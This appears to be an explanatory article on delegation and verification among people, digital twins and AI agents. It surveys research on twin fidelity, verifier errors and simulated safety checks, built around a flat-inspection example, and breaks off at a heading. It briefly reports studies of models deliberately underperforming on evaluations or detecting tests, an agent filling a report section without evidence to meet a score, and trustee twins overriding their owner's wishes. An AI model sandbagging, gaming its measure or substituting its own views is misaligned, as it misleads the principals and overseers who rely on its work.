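# Delegation and verification among people, digital twins and AI agents

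## How people, digital twins and AI agents come to share work

Delegation means getting a task done through somebody else, and verification means checking that the result meets the request. Both are as old as hired labour, but software can now give or receive tasks, and check work or have its own work checked. AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. Digital twins are computer models of a particular person, machine or building that answer questions about what they model. In some working environments, people, twins and agents all pass tasks to one another, so a program may give a person work or decide whether the person has done it properly.

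Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, made this possible once developers gave them tools and a lasting workspace. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the change from chatbots that answered in a single pass to systems that have their own files, browsers, logs and permissions, and can keep a task open and inspect its final state. An *autonomous agent* is an AI system of this kind that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without approval for each one. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) mentions Claude Duet, an experimental service released in October 2026 that continues delegated tasks while its user is away and notifies the user when it finishes or needs a decision.

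### A flat inspection

For example, a buyer who works abroad may want a flat inspected before she makes an offer. She asks an AI agent to produce a report. The agent cannot enter a building, so it hires a local inspector to visit, take photographs and measure damp, and it writes the report from what he sends. A second agent checks the report. The reporting agent asks the buyer's digital twin about matters of taste, such as whether she would accept a windowless kitchen.

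The *delegator* hands over a task, and the *delegatee* accepts it and must deliver the work. The *verifier* decides whether the delivered work meets its specification. The *principal* is the person or organisation a participant acts for. Here the principal is always the buyer, even when a program does the hiring.

| Task | Delegator | Delegatee | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce the report | Buyer | Reporting agent | Checking agent |
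| Visit the flat | Reporting agent | Inspector | Reporting agent |
| Answer questions of taste | Reporting agent | Buyer's twin | Nobody, until the buyer returns |
| Check the report | Buyer | Checking agent | Nobody, unless the buyer samples its verdicts |

The reporting agent fills all three roles in turn. Checking is also a delegated task, and it is the one most easily left unverified.

The arrangement relies on two kinds of document. A *specification* states in writing what the task requires and how the verifier will judge completion, including which rooms to inspect, how many damp readings to take and what counts as a defect. An *attestation* is a signed statement that a named party did or checked a named piece of work, such as the inspector's signature under his readings. Attestations matter most in a *delegation chain*, where each delegatee passes part of the task to another, because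 the buyer who first delegated the task never deals with the inspector who carries out the work.

### Two meanings of "digital twin"

Engineers were the first to use the term "digital twin". *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory bodies of the United States, defines a digital twin as a virtual construct that mimics a natural, engineered or social system, takes in fresh data from it, can predict its behaviour and informs decisions about it. Two-way interaction between the model and the original is central to this definition. A *system twin* is a digital twin in this engineering sense, a computer model of a machine, network or building that is kept up to date with the real one.

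A *personal twin* is an AI model that uses one real person's data to answer or act as that person would. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for such models, describes how the word "twin" moved from physical systems to agents that capture someone's style, preferences and personality. These models fit the engineering definition only loosely. A twin based on a single questionnaire, for example, takes in no new data and sends nothing back. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) call that a static snapshot, but want the same safeguards for it as for a twin once someone uses it to show what a specific person thinks. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) accepts that every twin of a person loses information and requires only that its answers be close enough to be useful.

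System twins usually connect an agent to a physical plant. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), the twin gives the agent the plant's current state and provides functions that turn the agent's output into operations. A system twin can also check an agent's plans. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a design in which a data centre's twin simulates an agent's action before the agent takes it, so that moving a workload does not overload a cooling circuit and slow a whole rack of machines. Personal twins substitute for a person's judgement. Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish simulating a person, as when a clinic tries out a treatment plan on a model of the patient, from acting as the person, as when a worker's twin answers her mail and attends her meetings. The buyer's twin simulates her when it predicts that she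 would dislike the kitchen, and it would act as her if it wrote to the seller to turn the flat down.

A personal twin and a system twin can operate in the same environment. If the building's managers run a system twin of its heating, the checking agent can compare the inspector's boiler readings with the twin's predictions. The buyer's personal twin can't help check the boiler, and the system twin holds no information about her taste in kitchens. Li, Cai and Bai (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems*, built a prototype in which agents for a clinic, a digital twin and a supplier of wearable sensors work under common admission rules. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a virtual town where companies can hire personal twins. Xu and colleagues want evaluators to measure how faithfully such a twin represents its person separately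 from how well it does the work.

### What passes from one party to the other

Delegation involves more than splitting a job among workers, because each worker also needs permission to do their piece, takes on a duty to finish it and may have to answer for it afterwards. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries, clear intent and some mechanism for trust between the parties. A program that cuts a long document into ten pieces for ten copies of a model has only decomposed the task, whereas sending an inspector into a stranger's home also requires the other elements of this definition.

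Authority is permission to act, and nobody can pass on permission they don't have. The buyer does not own the flat, so neither she nor her agent can authorise anyone to lift the floorboards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a chain of six conditions for safe delegation: the principal's authority to make the request, a correct reading of the request, permission for each action under current conditions, an environment that behaves as expected, observation of the final state and its side effects, and containment or recovery when something fails. An agent's fluent account of its work does not prove that any of these conditions has been met.

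*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) describes an architecture in which a principal can authorise a person, an organisation or an autonomous agent, each within a defined scope. Bonagiri and colleagues describe three levels of authority for personal twins. A twin with low authority only makes suggestions, one with medium authority carries out bounded tasks such as booking appointments, and one with high authority can spend money or commit its owner to decisions.

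Responsibility is the duty to bring the task about, and accountability is having to answer for the outcome. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the chain of contracts. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C fails, then A holds B liable and B seeks redress from C. They concede that long chains can leave an accountability vacuum, since ordinary users cannot audit a subcontractor's subcontractor. They therefore propose a contractual stopping point at which an agent either takes on full liability for everything downstream or halts and asks the human principal for fresh authority. Xu and colleagues also call an agent accountable for its result, but they mean only that somebody measures the result against the request, so an agent can be accountable in their sense without bearing any loss if it fails.

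The idea goes back to *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998), which argued that computer scientists could not define an agent as something that works "on behalf of" someone without a theory of delegation. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) set out that theory. In its notation, Delegates(A B x) means "A delegates x to B", where the task x is a pair (α, g) of an action α and the state g that it should produce. A delegates x when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in its own plan.

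That notion is very broad. It includes *weak* delegation, in which B may not know that A is relying on it. For example, a buyer who relies on the floor area in a seller's advertisement has weakly delegated the measuring. *Strict* delegation requires an agreement, after which both sides believe that B has committed itself to A. Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, later distinguished the basic notion from the institutional one, in which the delegator also empowers the delegatee and transfers resources and some of its own duties. The 2026 definition descends from the institutional notion and excludes weak delegation. It therefore fails to cover an agent that builds on another agent's published findings without any agreement.

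Two more distinctions from the 1999 paper apply to AI agents with little change. In *closed* delegation, the delegator specifies the action completely ("photograph every window from inside"). In *open* delegation, it specifies only a result ("find out whether the flat is sound") and leaves the means to the delegatee. Falcone and Castelfranchi thought some openness was unavoidable because the delegator often doesn't know the local conditions. But they also noted that a more intelligent and autonomous delegatee is more likely to deliver something the delegator didn't expect. The second distinction is about who checks the work. The delegator can leave the check to the delegatee, give it to a third party, drop it or keep it. The buyer could accept the inspector's word, use the checking agent, skip the check or go through the photographs herself.

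### The principal-agent problem

Economists use "agent" for anyone who acts for another, human or not. Their principal-agent problem arises when the delegatee has aims of its own and knows things about the work that the principal cannot see. The inspector earns the same fee whether or not he climbs into the loft. If his report reads "no defects seen", the buyer, who is abroad, cannot tell whether the roof is sound or he never looked at it. Paying him more changes little unless the pay depends on something she can observe. A classic remedy is a *stake*, money or standing that a participant forfeits if its work or verdict proves faulty. Stakes work less well against *collusion*, in which participants coordinate against the interest of the party they serve. For example, the seller might secretly pay both the inspector and the operator of the checking agent to overlook the damp.

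An AI agent draws no wage, but it can still fail its principal in much the same way, even without a hidden agenda. This can happen because its designers stated the objective badly or because it exploits a loophole in the measure of success. An agent whose score depends on filling every section of the report can fill in the loft section without a single photograph of the loft. Tomašev and colleagues say that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda. In a footnote, however, they cite experiments in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on evaluations or detected that they were being tested, so the claim is less certain than their main text suggests. They also expect it to stop being true once agents act for many different owners whose objectives the other parties do not know.

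A personal twin has no interests of its own, but it can serve those of whoever tuned it. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine Maya, a designer whose twin favours productivity over judgement. It commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have put bluntly.

Harm can also pass down a chain when nobody in it has a bad motive. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from organisation theory the *zone of indifference*, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If the buyer writes "keep the cost down", the reporting agent complies by booking the inspector for one hour, and the inspector complies by leaving out the loft.

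### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

*Ground truth* is the correct verdict on a piece of work, known independently of the verifier. A verifier can depart from it by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work.

| | Work meets its specification | Work fails its specification |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier approves | Correct acceptance | *False acceptance*: the buyer pays for a damp flat |
| Verifier refuses | *False rejection*: sound work goes unpaid and the visit has to happen again | Correct rejection |

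Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 100 reports are faulty, and that the checking agent approves 5 of those 20 and rejects 8 of the 80 sound ones. Its false acceptance rate is 5/20, or 25 per cent, and its false rejection rate is 8/80, or 10 per cent. It judges 87 of the 100 reports correctly. A verifier that approved everything would judge 80 correctly without catching any faulty reports, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a verifier. The share of approved reports that are faulty also depends on how many faulty reports were submitted. Here it is 5 of 77, or about 6 per cent. If half of all reports were faulty, the same error rates would raise it to about 22 per cent.

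False acceptance harms the principal, while false rejection first harms the delegatee, so a dishonest delegator may want a false rejection. Tomašev and colleagues list false reports of failure, made to ruin a competitor's reputation, among the attacks to expect in a market of agents.

Ground truth is sometimes hard to obtain. For the kitchen question, it is what the buyer herself would say. For the damp, it is the actual condition of the wall, but the checking agent has only photographs and numbers. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a research programme plan from the British public funding agency ARIA, treats as an open problem how an agent can tell whether a sensor reading is authentic or a physical process took place as claimed.

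### What changes when the participants differ

A firm that employs only people can take for granted that its workers tire, can lose their jobs and have roughly the same senses. None of this is true of every participant when people, digital twins and AI agents work together. In the table, "fact" marks what follows from how a participant is made or what a named work reports, and "assumption" marks what designers rely on without having measured it.

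| | Person | Personal twin | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Travel, rest and other work set the pace (fact) | Answers without waiting for its owner (fact) | Fast at each step, though whole tasks can run for days (fact) |
| Price | Paid for time or by the job (fact) | Cheap per answer once someone has gathered the data (assumption) | Cheaper than a person for routine work, after the cost of checking (assumption) |
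| What it can observe | The physical place, including smells and noise (fact) | Its data about its owner, and whatever others send it (fact) | Files, applications and sensors that it has permission to reach (fact) |
| Can someone rerun it? | No: a second visit costs as much and the inspector remembers the first (fact) | Yes, if the provider keeps the same version (fact) | Yes, from a saved state, but not where it has already changed the outside world (fact) |
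| Can someone punish it? | Yes, through pay, reputation and the courts (fact) | Not directly; the loss reaches its owner or provider (assumption) | Only through its operator, or a stake or reputation score; that this improves its conduct is an assumption |
| Do its errors resemble those of its own kind? | Less than those of agents do (assumption) | Yes, where twins share an underlying model (assumption) | Yes, where agents share an underlying model (assumption) |

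The entries on price are the most doubtful. Tomašev and colleagues weigh the speed and low cost of agents against the need for human judgement, but they argue this without measuring it. They also allow that on critical tasks, the cost of monitoring an agent may make a person cheaper. Xu and colleagues found that two agents with comparable accuracy when working alone can need different amounts of human assessment to reach the same standard of reliability. The price quoted for the reporting agent's work is therefore a poor guide to the total cost of a reliable report.

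A verifier can rerun a twin or an agent, which no employer has been able to do with a person. The buyer can ask her twin the kitchen question twenty times in different words and see whether the answer changes. ARIA's plan also lists things that agents might do and people cannot, such as reading another agent's code and simulating how it will behave, or proving that they have erased what they learned. These checks test consistency or conduct, but a twin that models its owner wrongly may give the same wrong answer all twenty times.

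*Correlated errors* are mistakes that several participants tend to make on the same items. They are harder to see than collusion because they require no agreement. Tomašev and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on a few underlying models could make failures cascade through a whole market. The same problem can arise in the inspection of a single flat. If the reporting agent and the checking agent run on the same model, and that model mistakes an old damp mark for a shadow, the checking agent repeats the error and its approval is no evidence on that point. The inspector, who touched the wall, might have caught the mistake if he had been asked to check the report.

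## Digital twins as delegatees and as verifiers

In the flat inspection, the buyer's personal twin only answers questions of taste. The buyer could also let it decide whether the finished report is good enough to pay for, which would make it a verifier as well as a delegatee. In both roles, its value depends on how closely it matches one person, and researchers have so far measured that mainly with survey questions.

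### Building a personal twin

The simplest personal twin is an ordinary language model that reads a text file about one person before answering each question. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) made such files from surveys for *Twin-2K-500*. They paid 2,058 American adults $37 each to answer 500 questions in three sittings and repeat 88 of them in a fourth, which took about two and a half hours in all. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and classic experiments on bias. The researchers set aside the 88 repeated questions as a test. They turned each person's other questions and answers into plain text, gave the text to a model, and told it to answer the test questions as that person would.

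Twins can also be built from interviews. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on current issues and following up on their answers. Participants received $60 for the interview and a first round of surveys and experiments, so the data for each twin cost tens of dollars, not counting the cost of running it.

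Using work traces removes the need for the sitting. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) describes GUM, a system that builds a model of its user from screen recordings and messages, with a level of confidence for what it infers. Such a record could include every property listing the buyer has lingered over, but it would not show how she behaves in a kitchen.

Long records are awkward to handle, but shortening them lowers accuracy by varying amounts. When Toubia and colleagues replaced the full text with a summary, accuracy on the test questions fell from 71.7 to 68.0 per cent. Park and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent when they reduced interviews to bullet points and to 67.1 per cent when they deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) suggests that organisation matters as well as length.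 Its scheme sorts a person's answers into three profiles, which cover their background, approach to decisions and values.

A developer can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on people's answers so that the model itself changes, not just its prompt. In the Twin-2K-500 experiments, light fine-tuning on 500 people gave 69.6 per cent, slightly worse than the plain prompt.

### Relaying, predicting and approving

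A twin can relay what its owner has already said. If the buyer wrote that she needs a second bedroom for her mother, the twin can repeat this and point to the message. Stating a preference she has never expressed is harder, because the twin has to infer it. To approve the inspection report, the twin must predict her standards, apply them to photographs and damp readings she has never seen, and have the authority to bind her to the result.

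Designers disagree about whether a twin should have that authority. Bonagiri and colleagues include a level at which a twin can spend money or commit its owner. Andersson and Elmqvist hold that a twin should never impersonate the person or commit actions on their behalf. Under their rule, the buyer's twin could warn the reporting agent that she would probably find the loft section not detailed enough, but it could not release the inspector's fee. Proof that she authorised the twin would show that it may act for her, but not that it predicts her views accurately.

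### The average answer and the person

A twin can look accurate simply because people resemble one another. If nearly everyone dislikes windowless kitchens, a model that knows nothing about the buyer will usually be right about her too. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, devised a test that removes this advantage. They treat each answer as a sum:

answer = average answer to that question + the person's deviation from the average

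deviation = stable signal + noise

The *stable signal* is the part of the deviation that returns when the same person answers the same question again, and the noise is the part that changes. The stable signal consists of the *person signal*, which is a general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people, and the *person-by-item signal*, which is particular to that person on that question.

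In a made-up example, the average answer about the windowless kitchen is 70, on a scale from 0 (no objection) to 100 (out of the question). The buyer objects to most things a little less than other people do, which lowers her answer by 5. She rarely cooks, so she minds this kitchen in particular much less, which lowers it by another 15. Noise on the day of the survey adds 4, so her answer is 70 − 5 − 15 + 4 = 54.

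Her twin predicts 72, which is 18 points too high. A common measure of accuracy, 100 minus the error, gives the twin 82 out of 100, but answering with the average of 70, without using any information about her, would have scored 84. The twin also places her 2 points above the average when she is 16 points below it. If the reporting agent discards any flat whose kitchen scores above 60, it will discard one she would have accepted.

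To detect this, Ahn and colleagues subtract the average human answer from both the person's answer and the twin's prediction. They then correlate the two sets of deviations across all people and questions, and square the result. A twin that always gives the average answer scores zero, while a score of 100 per cent means that predicted deviations rise and fall exactly in line with real ones.

They applied the test to predictions from four public datasets: Twin-2K-500; the Megastudy from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which put new studies to people from the same pool; ANES, an American political survey; and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments, 40 of which were not used to train the model. The accuracy columns use somewhat different formulas, so they are comparable only within a row.

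| Dataset | Model | Squared correlation with deviations | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 with full record | 4.44% | 75.80 | 76.91 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini with full record | 5.28% | 72.65 | 75.56 |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 10.77% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 1.83% | 71.36 | 73.30 |

The average answer outperformed the model every time, but the models' predictions did contain some information about individuals. When the researchers reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants in the same study, the score fell from 4.44 per cent to at most 0.036 per cent.

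People are inconsistent, so no twin could explain 100 per cent of the variance in their deviations. The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 can be used to estimate the maximum. Write a person's deviations on two occasions as d₁ = s + e₁ and d₂ = s + e₂, where s is the stable signal and the noise terms are unrelated to it and to each other. The two deviations then share only s, so the correlation between them equals the stable share of the variance, Var(s)/Var(d). That share was 61.2 per cent. No predictor could explain more, because the noise cannot be predicted even if s is known exactly. The twin's 5.28 per cent is about 9 per cent of that maximum.

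Most of what the twin missed is specific to the question. Of the 61.2 points, 54.8 are person-by-item signal and 6.4 are person signal. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent of the person-by-item signal, compared with about 10 per cent for the twin.

In the Megastudy, adding information raised the score slightly, from 0.10 per cent with an empty description to 2.19 per cent with demographics and 4.44 per cent with the full record. Other models given the task, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 2.19 and 3.44 per cent. Neither of those two is a current model, so the figures may understate what a twin could do now.

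Fine-tuning taught the model to produce a realistic variety of answers, but not which person gives which answer. In the Megastudy, the spread of its answers rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, while the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance in deviations. In Twin-2K-500, this signal fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points.

This also explains why studies of the same twins reached opposite conclusions. Toubia and colleagues reported that the twins were 71.7 per cent accurate, which is about 88 per cent of the human benchmark, the 81.7 per cent that people achieved when repeating their own answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that calculation, the twins reached 89.0 per cent of the benchmark, and predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6 per cent. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* instead correlated twins with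 people separately for each question, which gives no credit for predicting the average answer, and found a mean correlation of about 0.2.

### Where richer records help

The best-known positive result is a similar ratio. The first version of Park and colleagues' paper, in 2024, reported that twins reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, 85 per cent as accurately as the participants did themselves two weeks later. This figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, not the share of answers the twins got right.

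The current version reruns the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and reports the parts separately. People repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers. Twins with only demographic information matched 60.4 per cent, barely more than the 59.3 per cent for always picking the most common answer. Interviews raised accuracy to 69.4 per cent, and interviews combined with surveys raised it to 72.8 per cent. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92 per cent, but always picking the most common answer already scores 75 per cent on that scale. Twins given both interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, which is a more telling comparison.

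That is a much better result than in Twin-2K-500, where the average answer was more accurate than the twins. Park and colleagues also tested directly whether their twins captured what was individual about each person. The combined twins agreed with the real person on 73 per cent of answers and with a generic simulation, which had no information about anyone, on 64 per cent. Demographic twins agreed with the real person on only 61 per cent and with the generic simulation on 75 per cent.

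The most likely explanation for the difference is that some records are more relevant to the test questions than others. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still stated the answer to about one test question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Many of the Twin-2K-500 test questions come from experiments on bias, and a personality questionnaire is little help in predicting answers to those. Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast within that dataset. On ten questions about support for policies, the twin's predictions recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4 per cent of the variance in deviations. On 29 other questions, they recovered only 0.4 per cent, although about as much stable signal was available.

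Zhang and Ma (2026) varied the record in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. The full record gave the best results for predicting personality answers, and a subset chosen for its relevance to personality did nearly as well. But on the bias experiments, most correlations for single questions were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The buyer's twin would probably learn more about her taste in kitchens from a few pages about her past homes than from a few hundred answers about her character.

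Relevant information does not guarantee accurate predictions, though. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) added a study of how American partisans see one another, because they expected party identity to make individuals easier to predict. Newer models and richer records improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers a researcher would still need. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality and also found that many models stayed close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 was a limited exception.

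Fine-tuning did better in Park and colleagues' study, raising an open model from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent, but that model had trained on other participants' answers to the same test questions. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model scored 7.57 per cent on deviations in the studies it had trained on and 0.73 per cent in new ones. The buyer's twin has the harder task of predicting an opinion without such training data, because nobody has collected many people's opinions of this particular kitchen.

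### From answering questions to approving work

None of these survey experiments asked a twin to approve a piece of work, and they are weaker evidence of how well a twin would do so than their accuracy figures suggest. A survey question is complete and offers a few options, whereas a twin approving a report has to check it against its specification, and the decision may depend on noticing a missing photograph that no question mentions. Survey scores also treat all errors alike, so they don't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections.

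Approval also has consequences, and the evidence that twins can predict people's choices is weakest when those choices have consequences. Park and colleagues had participants play economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of the twins with the fullest record differed from people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Two hours of interview therefore made the twins no more accurate than predicting the average choice.

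Some results from Twin-2K-500 bear more directly on approval, and they suggest that twins are lenient. In one experiment, people judged a doctor's decision to operate more kindly when the operation had succeeded than when it had failed, while the twins rated it favourably in both cases. In another, about 45 per cent of people and only 4 per cent of twins refused a vaccine that carried a 5 per cent risk of death but prevented a disease with a 10 per cent risk. Toubia and colleagues wonder whether twins trust the medical profession more than people do. It is unknown whether the same leniency would extend to a building inspector, but in a verifier it would lead to false acceptance.

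Xu and colleagues propose a more suitable test. The evaluator finds cases in which the real person made or assessed a decision, keeps them out of the twin's record, and gives the twin comparable information. The buyer, for example, could judge twenty old inspection reports, some with known faults, before she leaves. Comparing the twin's verdicts with hers would show how well it represents her, and comparing both with the known faults would give its false acceptance and false rejection rates. Xu and colleagues also suggest comparing the twin with a professional agent that has a list of the person's preferences but does not try to imitate their judgement. If that agent predicts her verdicts equally well, the twin has captured nothing beyond the list.

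The two comparisons can give different results because *personal fidelity* and *professional competence* are different qualities. Xu and colleagues give the example of two analysts who weigh uncertainty differently and recommend different forecasts from the same records. Both forecasts may be sound, but a twin of one analyst should produce only hers. It should also reproduce her mistakes. If the buyer tends to dismiss damp as something that opening the windows will fix, a perfect twin will dismiss the damp reading too, and this will count towards its fidelity score. The twin can therefore reasonably judge whether the buyer could live with the kitchen, but it shouldn't be relied on to check whether the wall is dry.

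### When somebody doubts the twin

Suppose the buyer's brother is handling the offer, and her twin tells him that she would accept the windowless kitchen. He finds that hard to believe. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that someone in his position cannot tell where the problem lies. He would see the same message whether the twin's picture of her is incomplete (which they call a schema gap), he simply doesn't know her view (an epistemic gap), or the language model has malfunctioned, for instance by inventing something or by telling him what he seemed to want to hear.

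This *attribution problem* makes it difficult to learn when to trust a twin. People gradually learn where an ordinary tool fails because they can see its failures, such as a suggested route that is blocked or code that does not run. A twin fails by misrepresenting somebody's mind, and the person who could expose the error is absent. Andersson and Elmqvist conclude that the limits of a twin's reliability are "structurally unlearnable" for the people around it.

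Andersson and Elmqvist say the argument came out of engineering and design conversations about a simulated office in which agents represent real employees. They present no experiment, so how often colleagues blame the wrong cause remains unmeasured. "Unlearnable" also seems too strong, because the buyer will come back and her brother can then ask her about the kitchen. If he checked a sample of the twin's answers with her in this way, he would gradually learn which subjects it gets wrong. The argument does show that this knowledge has to come from her, which takes some of her time, because asking the twin more questions cannot supply it.

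Their remedies would make such checks easier and better targeted. An interface could mark whether the twin is repeating something the person wrote or inferring a view, and show any document the twin relies on. "She wrote in March that she eats out most nights" would give the brother evidence to examine, unlike a bare prediction. The twin could also flag questions that lie beyond its records and offer an easy way to send them to the real person. The survey results particularly support this last idea, since twins seem to do worst on questions far from anything in their records.

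Andersson and Elmqvist add that challenging a colleague's twin can feel like challenging the colleague, so people may keep their doubts to themselves. A more lifelike twin could make this worse. They cite design workshops on AI copies of managers, in which higher fidelity sometimes unsettled people instead of reassuring them.

### Following a person's wishes or serving her interests

A designer may be tempted to have a twin correct its owner's mistakes rather than faithfully repeat them. Political theorists have long argued about the same choice for elected representatives. A *delegate* votes as constituents would, while a *trustee* votes for what the representative judges to be good for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both roles with language models.

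They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional American voters and put policy proposals to four models. In the delegate condition, the model predicted how each voter would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how well each outcome would serve the voter. One version asked for a short-term and a long-term score for each vote and combined them as

U = α × (short-term score) + (1 − α) × (long-term score),

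where α is the weight on the short term. The model then voted for whichever option had the higher U. A low α makes for a far-sighted trustee, and raising it favours immediate benefits.

On five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change, far-sighted trustees voted more like the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent of voters under the delegate condition to nearly 100 per cent. On contested topics, the trustees moved towards the model's default, the position it took when it had no voter to represent. The share of votes matching that default rose from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The shift was largest for Republican and low-income voters.

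These two findings may be a single effect. Every model's default already matched the expert view on the topics with a consensus, so a trustee that merely drifted towards its default would appear to show good judgement on vaccines and bias on immigration. The experiment cannot distinguish better judgement from drift. The voters were also fictional and the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a twin built from a real person's records would behave.

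The risk still applies to the flat. A trustee twin might turn down the windowless kitchen because daylight is good for people, a sensible opinion that the buyer does not share. If a hundred buyers had twins running on the same model, those twins might all turn it down. It would be safer for the twin to predict the buyer's answer and report any concern for her interests separately, so that she can tell the two apart.

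### System twins as test benches

A system twin can test an agent's action before the agent takes it, as in the data-centre design from *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*. The simulation starts from the equipment's current state, and a rule compares the predicted outcome with fixed limits. Only an action that passes goes to the real equipment.

The best-documented case is a set of prototypes from the University of Stuttgart, which Yuchen Xia describes in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*. An operator states a task in ordinary language. Language-model agents break it down into a process, match each step to a service that the plant offers, and find the machine or software that provides it. In one use, agents run simulations to find workable settings for a process. The thesis reports that the prototypes produced mostly executable plans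 and correct commands. But they were demonstrations, and a factory that ran such simulation checks every day would face changes that a demonstration does not.

The approach's main weakness, as Xia notes, is that it depends on precise digital representations. A simulated check approves an action when the predicted outcome is safe, but the actual outcome can still be damaging if the twin starts from the wrong state, perhaps because a sensor has failed, or if its model of the equipment is out of date.

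The heating in the buyer's building shows how this defeats the check, again with invented figures. An agent working for the building's managers plans to run the heating hotter to dry out a damp flat. The twin predicts that pressure in the pipes will reach 2.6 bar, below the 3 bar at which a safety valve opens, and the agent goes ahead. But the vessel that absorbs the expanding water began leaking after engineers last adjusted the twin, so the simulation produced a false acceptance even though it ran as designed. The real pressure reaches 3.2 bar, and the valve sprays water over the boiler room.

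The agent had also relied on the twin for the state of the heating when it made the plan, so one wrong entry in the twin affected both the plan and its check. The problem gets worse if the agent tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best predicted result, because this favours settings for which the twin's predictions are too optimistic.

A safety margin helps. If past predictions have missed by up to 0.5 bar, the rule can reject any plan with a predicted pressure above 2.5 bar, which would have stopped this plan along with some harmless ones. After every approved action, the managers can also compare the predicted pressure with a reading from a separate gauge, and suspend automatic approval when the two diverge. Neither measure covers a new kind of fault. Xia still expects people to intervene where safety is at stake, which in this building means having a caretaker check the vessel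 before anyone turns up the heat.

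## Specifying, assigning and authorising a task

Suppose the buyer's first message to the reporting agent is "Find out whether this flat is worth an offer." That request is too vague for an inspector to quote a price or for a verifier to tell when the work is finished. Before anyone visits the flat, the agent has to turn the message into a specification, choose who will do the work and authorise them to do it.

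### Properties that affect the choice of delegatee

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, including its duration, its complexity and the resources it needs. The five in this table most affect who should do the work and how closely somebody should supervise it.

| Property | Meaning | Example from the flat | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | How easily someone can check the outcome | Floor area is easy to check; "no other defects" is not | If low, use a trusted delegatee or pay for close supervision |
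| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the effects | The agent can redraft a report but cannot unsend an offer | If low, set tighter limits and ask before acting |
| Criticality | How much harm a failure would do | Missing rot in the roof, as opposed to a scuffed door | If high, pay for better work and better checks |
| Subjectivity | How far success depends on preference | Whether the kitchen is pleasant | If high, involve the person whose preference counts |
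| Contextuality | How much background, some of it sensitive, the work requires | Judging whether she can afford repairs requires her finances | If high, keep the work among trusted parties |

A critical task may still be easy to check. The boiler pressure is critical, but anyone can read the gauge again. The most dangerous combination is an irreversible step that relies on a claim nobody can verify, such as when a buyer makes a binding offer because a report found "no other defects" and discovers a hidden fault only after the purchase.

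The specification also has to suit its reader. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *authority gradient* from aviation, where it means a gap in rank or skill wide enough to impede communication. A more capable delegator may assume knowledge that the delegatee lacks and write too little down, while the delegatee may hesitate to ask. For example, an agent might request readings "at the cold bridges" from an inspector who has never heard the term. Language models acting as delegatees can also be less likely to challenge a bad request, because they tend to follow instructions and please the user.

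### Splitting a task until someone can check each part

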